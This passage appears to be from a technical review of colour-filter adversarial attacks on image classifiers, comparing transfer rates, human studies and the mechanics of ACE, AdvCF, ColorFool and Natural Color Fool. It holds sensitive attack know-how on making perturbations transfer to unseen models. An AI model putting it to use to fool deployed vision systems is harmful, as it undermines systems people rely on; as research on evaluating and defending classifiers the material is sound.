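Only people can judge whether an attacked image is still a valid adversarial example, which depends on whether its label still fits and whether it looks suspicious. Few viewers can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, both of which are ImageNet categories, so a workable test of the label is to show the image alone, perhaps with a few reference photographs of the category, and ask whether the label fits, yes or no. A test of whether images look suspicious must also include unedited photographs, because people will call some of those odd too. If viewers flag 25% of attacked images and 10% of clean ones, the attack is responsible for only part of the 25%.

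The two questions can have different answers for the same picture, as with the bright green dog in the first section, so testing only one doesn't answer the other. The ACE paper includes neither test and lists a user study as future work. Yuan and colleagues rely on NIMA and example images.

With both answers for every image, the natural way to count success is jointly:

$$n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[T(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{viewers accept } y_i\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{viewers are not suspicious}\big].$$

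Separate averages can't replace this count. If an attack fools the target on 60% of images and 70% of its images pass both human tests, the share that does both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It would be near 30% if most of the images that fail a human test also fool the target, which is quite plausible for a strong filter.

### Equal transfer, then appearance

In the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues matched the attacks on transfer, loosening the others until their black-box success rates were roughly equal to AdvCF's. They considered it impractical to match how acceptable the images look, because each attack defines its changes in its own way. They gave I-FGSM a limit of 16/255 on the largest pixel change, DDN an $L_2$ limit of 6, and ReColorAdv a limit of 0.18 in its colour space, nearly three times the 16/255 of the tight version in the ACE paper. For cAdv, they reduced the number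 of colour clusters that supply hints to two. They do not mention a similar adjustment for ColorFool, which got 500 random trials.

The matching worked on three of the four targets:

| Target | I-FGSM | DDN | cAdv | ReColorAdv | ColorFool | AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 41.6 | 35.8 |
| VGG-19 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 37.0 | 27.2 | 29.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
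| AlexNet | 30.1 | 25.9 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 69.6 | 62.1 |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 5 to 10 points on the first three targets but nearly 44 on AlexNet. One setting per attack cannot equalize the rates on all targets at once, so "equal transfer" here means equal transfer to the three newer networks.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the appearance of the four colour attacks, using the 222 images on which each attack had fooled at least one black-box model. Paid online workers saw the original above two attacked versions and chose the version they would find more acceptable to share on social media. Some trials were traps with two identical versions. The researchers used these to find the ten most reliable workers for each image, which left 262 of the 346 participants.

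The table gives the percentage of choices in which workers preferred the attack in the row to the attack in the column.

| | cAdv | ReColorAdv | AdvCF | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | – | 55.7 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 44.3 | – | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| AdvCF | 32.0 | 32.9 | – | 60.1 |
| ColorFool | 26.0 | 30.3 | 39.9 | – |

AdvCF beat ColorFool but lost clearly to ReColorAdv and cAdv. Zhao and colleagues attribute ReColorAdv's advantage to its tighter limits on colour than on brightness, since people are more sensitive to colour changes. Between AdvCF and cAdv, workers preferred AdvCF in pictures where its colours suited the objects and cAdv in the others.

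Ten workers judge each of the 222 images, giving 2,220 choices per pair of attacks. If those choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points, but workers looking at the same two pictures tend to agree. In the worst case, the ten choices for an image count as one, and the margin rises to about 6.5 points. Even then, AdvCF's lead over ColorFool is statistically significant, but cAdv's lead over ReColorAdv, 55.7% to 44.3%, might not be.

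The workers' ranking casts further doubt on NIMA. Among these three attacks, they placed cAdv first, ReColorAdv second and ColorFool last, but the technical NIMA scores that Yuan and colleagues published put them in the reverse order. The two papers used different settings, but Zhao and colleagues had loosened cAdv and ReColorAdv to make them transfer better, which should have made their images less appealing to the workers.

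The study showed viewers the original image, which encourages them to prefer whichever version changed less, although the AdvCF paper itself argues that people see adversarial images without the original beside them. A forced choice also ranks two images but doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Nobody asked the workers what the images showed. The study used only the 222 images that every attack could handle, and these may be easier to attack than the rest.

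### Equal quality and the trade-off curve

The reverse design fixes how odd the images look and compares transfer. This matches an attacker's goal more directly, since an attacker usually has a rough limit on oddness and wants the highest success within it. Zhao and colleagues objected that the attacks have no common control for appearance. A researcher can get around this by running each attack at several strengths, having people judge the results, and picking the strength at which people accept, say, 80% of its images.

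Most research on norm-bounded attacks already compares them under equal norm limits. Wang and colleagues run every attack in their 2026 benchmark with the same limit of 16/255. However, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) reports that attacks under the same norm limit differ dramatically in how visible they are, both on a range of measures and in a user study. The paper, a set of evaluation guidelines whose first author, Zhengyu Zhao, also led the ACE and AdvCF papers, recommends using several measures of visibility instead of one.

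The guidelines also ask researchers to compare each attack with others of its own kind under fair settings. When the reviewers did this, DI, an early attack that resizes and pads the image at random, beat all the similar attacks that came later. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, however, 13 of the 18 other attacks that transform the input have a higher average than DI. The settings may explain the disagreement, because many later attacks average their gradients over more copies of the image, which takes more computation. Wang and colleagues also complain about weak comparisons. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, averages 48.8% on the 12 models and defences other than the surrogate, while two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 31.0% and 34.9%.

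Comparing attacks at a single level of naturalness or transfer can mislead, because their ranking may change at another level. Suppose attack A fools the target on 20% of images at a strength where 90% of its images look natural, and on 40% at a strength where 60% do. Attack B fools it on 10% and 55% of images at the same two levels of naturalness. A is better if the attacker needs 90% of images to look natural, but B is better if 60% is enough. The ranking also changes when the attacks are matched by transfer rate. A's images look natural more often than B's at 20% transfer but less often at 40%, assuming that both attacks change steadily between the two points.

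One way to compare attacks is to plot how well they transfer against how natural their images look, over the whole range of attack strengths. If one attack's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that attack is better whatever level of naturalness is required. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on how unnatural the images are allowed to look, which a single ranking would hide. This method takes a lot of labour, because people have to judge the images from every attack at every strength.

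The organisers of the 2021 ImageNet competition needed a single ranking, so their preliminary score multiplied success by terms based on FID and LPIPS. Under this formula, an entry with 80% success and a combined quality term of 0.6 ties with one that has 60% success and a term of 0.8. This trade-off between success and quality does not follow from any security requirement, and a different formula could have changed the order. Because the score combines averages, it also does not show whether the images that fooled the targets were the ones that looked good. The human judges in the final round at least removed the dependence on FID and LPIPS.

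### Is success unrelated to image quality?

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that stronger edits transfer more. It tested seven norm-bounded attacks on tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays, with five limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Across 3,500 combinations of attack, limit, dataset and models, the success rate had a correlation of $-0.11$ with SSIM and 0.03 with the $L_2$ distance. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or $-1$ means a perfect one. On convolutional networks, average black-box success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% while the limit grew sixteenfold. The study concludes that success and image quality are separate dimensions and that researchers should report both.

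The advice is sound, but the evidence for separate dimensions is not. The researchers used models trained on ImageNet photographs and did not train them further on medical images, so it is unclear how well the models could recognise skin lesions or tissue types. The study counts any wrong label after the attack as a success, so its success rates are raw error rates, and it does not report the error rate on unaltered images. Random guessing would be wrong 86% of the time among the seven skin categories and 89% among the nine tissue types. If the models were mostly wrong before the attack, a stronger attack had few correct labels left to overturn, which would keep the rates flat.

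Pooling the 3,500 combinations would weaken the correlation even with good models, because the combinations mix easy targets with hard ones and white-box tests with black-box ones. Success could rise with the limit for every pair of models and the overall correlation could still be close to zero, because success varies much more between pairs than it does with the limit.

The study also found that its quality measures agree closely with one another. Two of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the $L_2$ distance, must agree because PSNR is calculated from the logarithm of the mean squared pixel change. For images of one size, PSNR falls whenever the $L_2$ distance rises, so reporting both adds no information.

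On ordinary photographs, attacks transfer much more often when the limit is looser. BIM (also called I-FGSM) transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 on 5.0% of images at 2/255 in the ACE paper and on 34.5% at 16/255 in the AdvCF paper. The AdvCF test also used more steps and may have counted a different set of images, but these are unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise.

### Do unrestricted attacks transfer better than norm-bounded ones?

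Papers on colour attacks often claim that unrestricted perturbations generally transfer better than small ones. Shamsabadi and colleagues argued this in the ColorFool paper, saying that small perturbations have limited success on unseen classifiers, and reported that ColorFool transferred better than five earlier attacks. Zhao and colleagues made a similar case for ACE, which beat all three norm-based rivals on every target. On AlexNet, ACE succeeded on 41.1% of images, compared with about 8% for the rivals.

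The ACE result depends on how much the rival attacks changed the images. FGSM and BIM could move each pixel by only 2 levels, a quarter of the common limit of 8. C&W had no such cap, but it searches for a small $L_2$ change, and its images had an $L_2$ distance of only 3.0 from the originals, compared with 40.6 for ACE. The comparison shows that a large smooth edit transfers better than a nearly invisible one, but not that changing colour works better than other edits that are equally visible.

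With the limit at 16/255, ACE loses its lead on ResNet-50, where its success rate is 16.4% and I-FGSM's is 34.5%. I-FGSM's rate would still be higher if ACE had succeeded on every image that the ACE paper left out. On AlexNet, ACE keeps its lead, 41.1% to 30.1%.

AdvCF's matched test also gives mixed results. I-FGSM's 34.5% and AdvCF's 35.8% on ResNet-50 are close because the researchers tuned the attacks to match there, which required a limit of 16/255 for I-FGSM. The results on the other networks, which were not tuned to match, are more informative. The colour attacks have a large lead on AlexNet, but I-FGSM is ahead of both AdvCF and ColorFool on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, so the claim fails on two of the three newer networks.

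I-FGSM is also a weak representative of norm-bounded attacks. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues generate images on ResNet-50 with a norm limit of 16/255 and test them on seven other undefended models. I-FGSM has an average transfer rate of 19.6%. MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next, averages 34.3%. MEF, which looks for images whose close neighbours also fool the surrogate, averages 86.7%, and OPS, which computes its gradients through many random transformations and perturbations, averages 96.5%. These averages differ by up to 77 points under the same norm limit, so norm-bounded attacks have no typical transfer rate to compare a colour attack against.

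Two target architectures appear in both this benchmark and Yuan and colleagues' tests, which allows a rough comparison with Natural Color Fool. All figures are raw error rates in percent on the same 1,000 photographs.

| Attack | Type | Surrogate | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | ResNet-18 | 72.7 | 48.3 |
| I-FGSM | Norm-bounded | ResNet-50 | 33.6 | 17.7 |
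| MI-FGSM | Norm-bounded | ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 37.4 |
| MEF | Norm-bounded | ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| OPS | Norm-bounded | ResNet-50 | 98.6 | 98.7 |

Natural Color Fool beats the older norm-bounded attacks but loses by a wide margin to the newer ones. The surrogates differ, and the copies of Inception-v3 apparently do too, since I-FGSM's 17.7% is lower than the 19.2% that Yuan and colleagues measured on clean images. These differences are too small to explain a gap of 40 or 50 points on Inception-v3. The best norm-bounded attacks therefore now have higher raw transfer rates than the best of these colour filters.

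Considering how visible the changes are could still reverse the judgement. A change of up to 16 levels in every pixel can leave visible grain on skies and walls, whereas a good recolouring leaves none. But the matched user study that might have tested this did not include I-FGSM and DDN, and Yuan and colleagues compared Natural Color Fool only with other colour attacks. The closest to a direct test is the 2021 competition, where AdvRandom's norm-bounded images won the human-judged final. But the team had 16 networks for building and checking its images, which may have helped it win as much as the kind of change it made.

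## Why does a filter that fools one classifier often fail on another?

ACE, the colour-curve attack from 2020, fools ResNet-50 on 98.3% of images when it can use that network's gradients. The same images fool VGG-19 only 15.8% of the time, DenseNet-121 13.2% and Inception-v3 6.0%. The full transfer matrix from Zhao and colleagues has surrogates in the rows, targets in the columns and success rates in percent:

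| Surrogate | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.5 | 98.3 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
| VGG-19 | 39.5 | 11.3 | 98.5 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 46.5 | 18.5 | 15.2 | 98.4 | 5.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 93.2 |

The average transfer rate over all pairs of different models is 17.4%. Even closely related models are often fooled by different images. In a separate test on photographs of scenes, images made to fool ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 30.5% of the time, and images made to fool ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-50 22.4% of the time.

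Differences between the networks cannot fully explain why attacks fail to transfer. In the ACE paper's transfer matrix, attacks from ResNet-50 to AlexNet succeed on 48.5% of photographs, while attacks from AlexNet to ResNet-50 succeed on 6.3%. Both rates cover the same photographs, because the matrix includes only those on which the two models agreed. Since two models are equally similar in both directions, the size of the edit or the target's own sensitivity must also matter.

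### Stopping just past the surrogate's boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is where the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class have equal scores. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the surrogate's boundary may not have reached the target's.

Suppose a filter has a single parameter, its strength $s$, and $s = 0$ leaves the photograph unchanged. Let the margins of the surrogate and the target be

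$$m_S(s) = 3 - 10s, \qquad m_T(s) = 4 - 8s.$$

The surrogate's label flips at a filter strength of 0.3 and the target's at 0.5. If the attack stops just past 0.3, the target still labels the image correctly, with a margin of almost 1.6. Any strength above 0.5 would fool both models. To reach that range, the attack must continue until the surrogate's margin is below $-2$, which requires a confidence setting $\kappa$ above 2 in the margin loss.

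Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, distinguish attacks that seek the smallest change that fools a classifier from attacks that seek the most confident mistake within a set limit on the change. They say it is widely acknowledged that the second kind transfers better.

Whether ACE and AdvCF stop too early depends on details that their papers leave out. ACE continues past the first wrong label until the optimisation stops making progress or reaches its step limit. With $\kappa = 0$, however, progress would end at the boundary, because beyond it only the penalty still acts, and it pulls the curve back. The ACE paper gives no $\kappa$ for ACE. The value of 40 in the paper is for C&W, a norm-bounded attack used for comparison.

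AdvCF returns a version of the image that fools the surrogate, but its published algorithm does not specify which one if several do, and Zhao and colleagues do not give its $\kappa$. It has no penalty to limit the change, and its steps are very large. In the ImageNet tests each step has length 1, which moves each of the 64 parameters by 0.125 if spread evenly. That is more than half of the permitted range, which runs from 0.016 to 0.25. ACE's optimiser moves a parameter by about 0.01 per step. AdvCF could therefore land well past the surrogate's boundary even with $\kappa = 0$, which might be one reason why it transfers about twice as often as ACE. This is conjecture, since neither paper reports how transfer changes with $\kappa$ or the step size.

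AlexNet's row in the matrix fits the idea. AlexNet is easy to fool, so an attack that stops at its decision boundary should produce a mild edit. ACE images made on AlexNet fool ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 6.7% of the time on average, compared with 14.5% for images made on Inception-v3. AdvCF images transfer almost equally well from either surrogate. Some of the difference for ACE may come from how its success rate is calculated, because the photographs on which AlexNet agrees with a better network are probably easy to classify.

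The clearest evidence comes from pixel-noise attacks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all labelled correctly, and ran the same attack with small and large steps. Every image fooled its surrogate at both step sizes. Small steps changed the pixels by a root mean square of 1.2 to 1.6 levels out of 255, and the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of the images correctly. Large steps changed the pixels by about 23 levels, and the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. Random noise of that size left accuracy at 67% to 86%, so the size of the change explains only part of the drop.

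Pushing further does not always help, though. When Liu and colleagues gradually increased the noise along VGG-16's gradient for one photograph, ResNet-152's label switched between right and wrong several times, so four separate ranges of noise fooled ResNet-152. With $\kappa = 40$, the C&W attack in the ACE paper aims far beyond the surrogate's boundary, yet it fooled ResNet-50 on only 4.7% of images. The paper does not report how many of the attack's images reached that margin.

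### A filter can move an image in only a few directions

A filter attack can exploit the surrogate classifier's sensitivity to pixel changes only through the changes that the filter's parameters can produce, whereas a norm-bounded attack can adjust each pixel individually.

Write $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the gradients of the two models' margins with respect to the pixel values, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each pixel changes when each filter parameter changes. By the chain rule, the surrogate's gradient with respect to the parameters is

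$$\nabla_\theta m_S = J^\top g_S.$$

If the attacker takes a small step of length $\alpha$ against this gradient, the target's margin changes by approximately

$$\Delta m_T \approx -\alpha\,\frac{(J^\top g_S)\cdot(J^\top g_T)}{\|J^\top g_S\|_2} = -\alpha\,\|J^\top g_T\|_2 \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' filter gradients. Multiplying by $J^\top$ projects the responses at several hundred thousand pixel values onto 64 directions, if the colour channels share a curve. The attack transfers to first order only if the models agree in those directions. Agreement elsewhere is of no use to it.

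The three brightness values from the earlier gradient step make this concrete. The filter changed 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 by $-0.04$, $-0.069$ and $-0.017$. The surrogate's derivatives were $+1$, $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, so its margin fell by 0.066. Now take a target with derivatives $+1$, $-1$ and $-0.5$, which differs from the surrogate only at the middle value. Its margin changes by

$$-0.04 + 0.069 + 0.009 = +0.038,$$

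so the filter has made the target more confident in the correct label. A norm-bounded attack that moved each value by 0.04 in the direction that suits the surrogate would have lowered the target's margin by 0.02.

The number of useful directions can be well below 64. If a photograph's values all lie within one quarter of the brightness scale, only 16 pieces of a shared curve affect its contrast. The pieces below that quarter together add just one more direction, because they can only brighten or darken the whole image. The pieces above it have no effect, so the total is 17. Zhao and colleagues suggest adapting the filter to each image's range of colours, partly because photographs differ in this way.

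A filter can change an image in only a few directions, which could also help an attack. If most classifiers respond similarly to a darker or more contrasty picture, projecting onto those directions would keep the shared response and discard the pixel-level details on which the classifiers differ. Liu and colleagues found that the pixel gradients of different ImageNet networks are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.01 to 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), although two random directions in a 224-by-224 colour image would typically give about 0.003. The cosine for filter gradients is easy to compute, but neither the ACE paper nor the main text of the AdvCF paper reports it. Without it, the projection explains how a filter can fail on another classifier, but we can't tell how often that happens.

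### Models rely on colour to different degrees

One network might recognise a school bus mainly by its yellow paint and another by its windows and wheels. Turning the bus grey would then fool only the first. In the formula above, the second network has a small $\|J^\top g_T\|_2$, so even a well-aimed filter barely lowers its margin.

The best measurements of this come from newer classifiers. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, made adversarial images on Vision Mamba, a network that processes image patches in sequence without the attention mechanism of a transformer. They ran two colour attacks and DiffAttack, which reworks the photograph with a diffusion model. The success rates on eight unseen targets, in percent, were:

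| Target | ColorFool | Natural Color Fool | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.7 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 51.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 24.1 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| ViT | 18.6 | 36.4 | 62.7 |
| DeiT | 12.9 | 30.5 | 63.4 |
| Swin | 10.2 | 25.7 | 57.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 9.2 | 25.0 | 49.7 |
| MambaVision | 6.8 | 19.7 | 52.7 |

The eight targets rank in the same order under both colour attacks, although the attacks choose colours in different ways. DiffAttack does about equally well against targets at the top and bottom of this ranking, so the resistance of ConvNeXt and MambaVision seems specific to colour changes. The paper does not give error rates on clean images, but these are unlikely to explain the 33-point gap between ResNet-50 and MambaVision under ColorFool. In Yuan and colleagues' 2022 test on the same dataset, ResNet-50 mislabelled only 7.5% of the clean images.

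Differences in training are a likely cause. The usual recipes for DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt include random changes of brightness, contrast and colour, while the older recipe for ResNet-50 mostly crops and flips photographs. Two results already described support this. ColorFool raised the error of ViT-S far more than that of DeiT-S, although the two have nearly the same architecture, and training on AdvCF images made a CIFAR-10 classifier much harder to fool with direct ColorFool attacks.

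The evidence on architecture is weaker. Zhao and colleagues guess that Inception-v3 resists AdvCF because of its heavily engineered design, which combines filters of several sizes and has extra classifiers attached during training. They do not test this, which would require training different architectures on the same photographs with the same augmentation.

The accuracy each network loses under an ordinary, unoptimised recolouring would directly measure how much it relies on colour. The AdvCF paper reports this loss for one classifier, apparently Inception-v3. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 86.2% under one popular Instagram style and to 87.8% under another. Repeating this test on every target would show whether the classifiers that lose the most accuracy are also the ones that filters fool most often.

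### The limit that keeps an edit natural

An attack may know which way to go and still not be allowed to go far enough. Return to the filter with one strength parameter, set $\kappa$ to 3 so that the attack has reason to continue past the target's boundary, and add a penalty of $12.5s^2$ for unnatural colours. The attack now minimises

$$3 - 10s + 12.5s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s = 0.4$. The surrogate is wrong by a margin of 1 and the target is still right by 0.8. Raising $\kappa$ further would change nothing, because the penalty stops the search first.

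Such a limit can affect the surrogate and the targets very differently. When Zhao and colleagues loosened the colour limit in ReColorAdv, its success rate on the surrogate, Inception-v3, rose from 79.3% to 89.2%. On AlexNet, the rate more than tripled, from 9.8% to 31.2%, and it also more than tripled on ResNet-50. The tight limit had allowed colour changes large enough to fool the surrogate most of the time, but seldom large enough to fool the other models. The looser version also used a higher learning rate, so the change in limit may not explain the whole increase.

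This cannot be the main problem for AdvCF. Its parameter bound rules out very little, yet its images fool Inception-v3 only about 16% of the time.

### Do the general theories of transfer apply to colour?

Demontis and colleagues derive three influences on transfer by treating the target's loss as approximately linear. An attack does more damage if the target has large gradients and if those gradients point in a similar direction to the surrogate's. The third influence is how irregular the surrogate's loss is. An attack on a very irregular surrogate can end in a local optimum that exists only in that model and would disappear if it were retrained on different data. Simpler models tend to have smoother losses and therefore make better surrogates. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), a later study of CIFAR-10 classifiers, also associates smoothness with lower complexity.

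Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, but they did not test colour filters. Their mathematics extends easily to filters, because the formula for $\Delta m_T$ already contains the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's, with both gradients taken with respect to the filter's parameters. It is still an open question whether these quantities predict which filters transfer.

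ACE's matrix offers a partial check. Large gradients in AlexNet could explain why filters built on ResNet-50 fool AlexNet so much more often than the reverse. Alignment cannot, because it is the same in both directions, at least near the original photograph. The prediction that simpler surrogates transfer better fits less well, because AlexNet is the simplest of the five networks and ACE's worst surrogate. This is not a clean test, however, because Demontis and colleagues vary complexity largely through training settings such as regularisation, whereas ACE's matrix compares different architectures.

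Liu and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of five networks by adding noise to one photograph of an anemone fish, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. In the plane of these two directions, the region that each network labelled correctly had nearly the same outline. Large changes can therefore transfer even when the gradients at the starting point hardly agree. VGG-16's region also had a small hole that the others lacked, and noise that ended there would fool only VGG-16. The outlines come from one photograph and pixel noise, so they give little indication of where the boundaries lie along a colour curve.

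Another theory concerns the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns, known as non-robust features, that help predict the label but that people do not notice. Networks trained on the same photographs may learn many of the same patterns, and noise that disturbs them would then fool several networks at once. Zhao and colleagues use this theory to explain why pixel noise always fooled the image-quality model NIMA while AdvCF often failed. They suggest that NIMA had learned robust features for uniform colour changes, and that the noise worked by altering non-robust ones.

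If that is right, a smooth filter misses much of what networks have in common. But networks can also share shortcuts based on colour. Any other network trained on ImageNet could have learned the link between blue water and tench that seems to have misled Bhattad and colleagues' classifier. The theory could therefore predict either good or bad transfer for a colour attack, and the NIMA experiment did not test transfer between models.

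### Why is a chosen label harder to transfer?

An untargeted attack transfers if both models mislabel the image, while a targeted attack transfers only if both give the label the attacker chose. Suppose that, as a filter gets stronger, the surrogate model's label changes from "dog" to "cat" at a strength of 0.3 and to "fox" at 0.7. The target model's label changes from "dog" to "wolf" at 0.5 and to "cat" at 0.8. At 0.6 both models are wrong, so the untargeted attack transfers. A targeted attack aiming for "cat" doesn't transfer, because no strength makes both models output "cat".

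In Liu and colleagues' 2016 experiments, targeted noise made on one network always produced the chosen label on that network, but did so on the others only 0% to 4% of the time. Increasing the noise from about 23 levels to about 31 did not raise the rate on the others. Making the noise on four networks at once raised the rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%, depending on which network was the fifth. Untargeted noise made on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time.

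One reason is that the plane around the anemone fish image contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels for any network, so it did not contain most labels an attacker might choose. When two networks both mislabelled an image made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, far more often than chance would predict. But the attack had not targeted those labels, so an attacker who needs a specific label cannot rely on this agreement.

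Liu and colleagues also submitted targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier with its own set of labels. Of the images generated using VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to their true content, but only 2% received a label close to the target. Of those generated using several networks, 76% received unrelated labels and 18% received a label close to the target. The researchers judged by eye which labels were close.

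Colour attacks have even less freedom. There may be no colour curve that makes the surrogate, let alone another model, classify a dog as a teapot. Zhao and colleagues say targeted misclassification is hard for colour attacks, and they tested AdvCF only without a target label, as the ColorFool and ReColorAdv papers had done with their own attacks. The cAdv paper did test targeted attacks, but Zhao and colleagues say the images looked unnatural because they needed large, localised colour changes.

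### Searching with the target's own scores

A failed transfer doesn't show whether the target is robust to natural changes in general or only to those found using the surrogate. Song and colleagues (2026) help separate these possibilities by running the same search with feedback from different models.

Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA) edits photographs by written instruction. A language model that can view images proposes a new background, a change of weather and a change of material or colour. An image editor carries out each instruction, and the classifier under attack returns its scores. ASA keeps the instruction that brings the classifier closest to a mistake, combines it with others if that helps, and has the language model propose similar ones. It stops after 100 queries, or earlier if the classifier is wrong and the language model accepts the picture as a plausible edit with the same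 main subject.

The table compares success rates, in percent, for searches that used the target's own scores and for images that ASA had found using Swin's scores.

| Target | Search on the target itself | Images found on Swin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 56.1 | 38.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2 | 47.1 | 40.1 |
| DeiT | 88.0 | 50.7 | 37.3 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
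| MambaVision | 77.9 | 36.7 | 41.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 97.7 | 62.3 | 35.4 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 95.9 | 54.6 | 41.3 |

Successful searches needed only 6 to 14 queries on average. So for most photographs, some edit passed the plausibility check and fooled the target, but the search on Swin often produced a different one. The gap stays between 35 and 41 points, even though some targets are much easier to fool than others.

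Part of that gap may again come from stopping early, since ASA stops at the first plausible image that crosses the boundary instead of searching for one that is misclassified more confidently. The absolute rates also warrant some caution, because the study does not report errors on clean images and used a language model rather than a person to judge whether the subject had survived the edit. ASA can also replace a whole background, so its success does not prove that a colour curve could fool each target.

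Song and colleagues then reused the instructions on 21,500 other photographs of the same classes, without searching again. With the instructions found on Swin, Swin misclassified 36.7% of these photographs and ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5%. Swin was no longer especially vulnerable, as it had been on the original photographs, which suggests that how well an edit fits its surrogate depends heavily on the individual image. Some of these errors would have occurred without the edits. The ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues used in 2016 mislabelled 27.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs without any attack.

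An attacker can also use the target's labels to improve the surrogate. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, note that ordinary transfer attacks carry no guarantee of success. Their method trains a surrogate to copy the target's labels on photographs similar to the one under attack, then uses the surrogate to make an adversarial image and submits it to the target. If the image does not fool the target, the label it receives is added to the training data, and the next search covers a smaller region around the failed attempt. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the surrogate, this process finds an adversarial image within a fixed number of rounds. The proof covers norm-bounded noise. Because the method queries the target repeatedly, it is no longer a transfer attack in the single-submission sense.

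## Does allowing larger or more varied changes improve transfer?

Larger changes usually transfer better, at least when an attacker loosens the limit on a single method. The two ReColorAdv settings that Zhao and colleagues ran in the ACE paper, both with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, show this on all four targets. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Limit 16/255 | Limit 51/255 | Ratio |
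|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (surrogate) | 79.3 | 89.2 | 1.1 |
| AlexNet | 9.8 | 31.2 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 3.5 |
| VGG-19 | 3.4 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

Some of the extra transfer probably came from photographs on which the tighter attack had already fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, but AlexNet needed a larger edit. The looser attack fooled AlexNet on 134 more of the 625 photographs that count for AlexNet, but it fooled Inception-v3 on only about 99 more of all 1,000. If it still fooled Inception-v3 on every photograph where the tighter attack had, at least 35 of the new AlexNet successes were on photographs where the result for Inception-v3 did not change. The tighter attack had probably already fooled Inception-v3 on most of these.

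The looser version's learning rate was also five times as high, which could have produced larger edits by itself.

Zhao and colleagues varied ACE's penalty and number of curve pieces, and AdvCF's number of pieces and bound, but they measured only white-box success, which predicts transfer poorly. In the table above, for example, the success rate on the surrogate rose by an eighth while the rates on the targets at least tripled.

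### How Natural Color Fool recolours an image

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier colour attacks transfer poorly because they restrict colour changes too much in order to keep images looking natural. Their 2022 attack, Natural Color Fool, sets no limit on how far a photograph's colours may shift. It tries to keep the result natural by choosing colours that real objects have.

The attack first runs a segmentation network that distinguishes 150 classes, such as "car" or "mountain". For each class in the picture, it then picks a colour distribution at random from a library that Yuan and colleagues built from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled regions. They sorted the objects of each class into 20 groups by colour style and kept the colours of one object from each group, so a car can take its colours from any of 20 real cars.

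Next, the attack mixes the chosen distributions in proportion to the area each class covers. The mixture, $H$, is the target colour distribution for the whole picture. The attack then moves the photograph's colours towards $H$.

Let $x$ be the colour of a pixel, written as three numbers in the Lab system (lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow). Let $\mu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$ be the mean and covariance matrix of all the colours in the photograph, and $\mu_H$ and $\Sigma_H$ those of the target mixture. The new colour is

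$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad \text{where } T\Sigma_x T^\top = \Sigma_H.$$

The first equation shifts the average colour to its new position, and the second makes the spread of colours match. Many matrices $T$ satisfy the second equation. Yuan and colleagues use the Monge–Kantorovich solution from the theory of optimal transport, which moves the colours as little as possible on average:

$$T = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_x^{1/2}\,\Sigma_H\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_x^{-1/2}.$$

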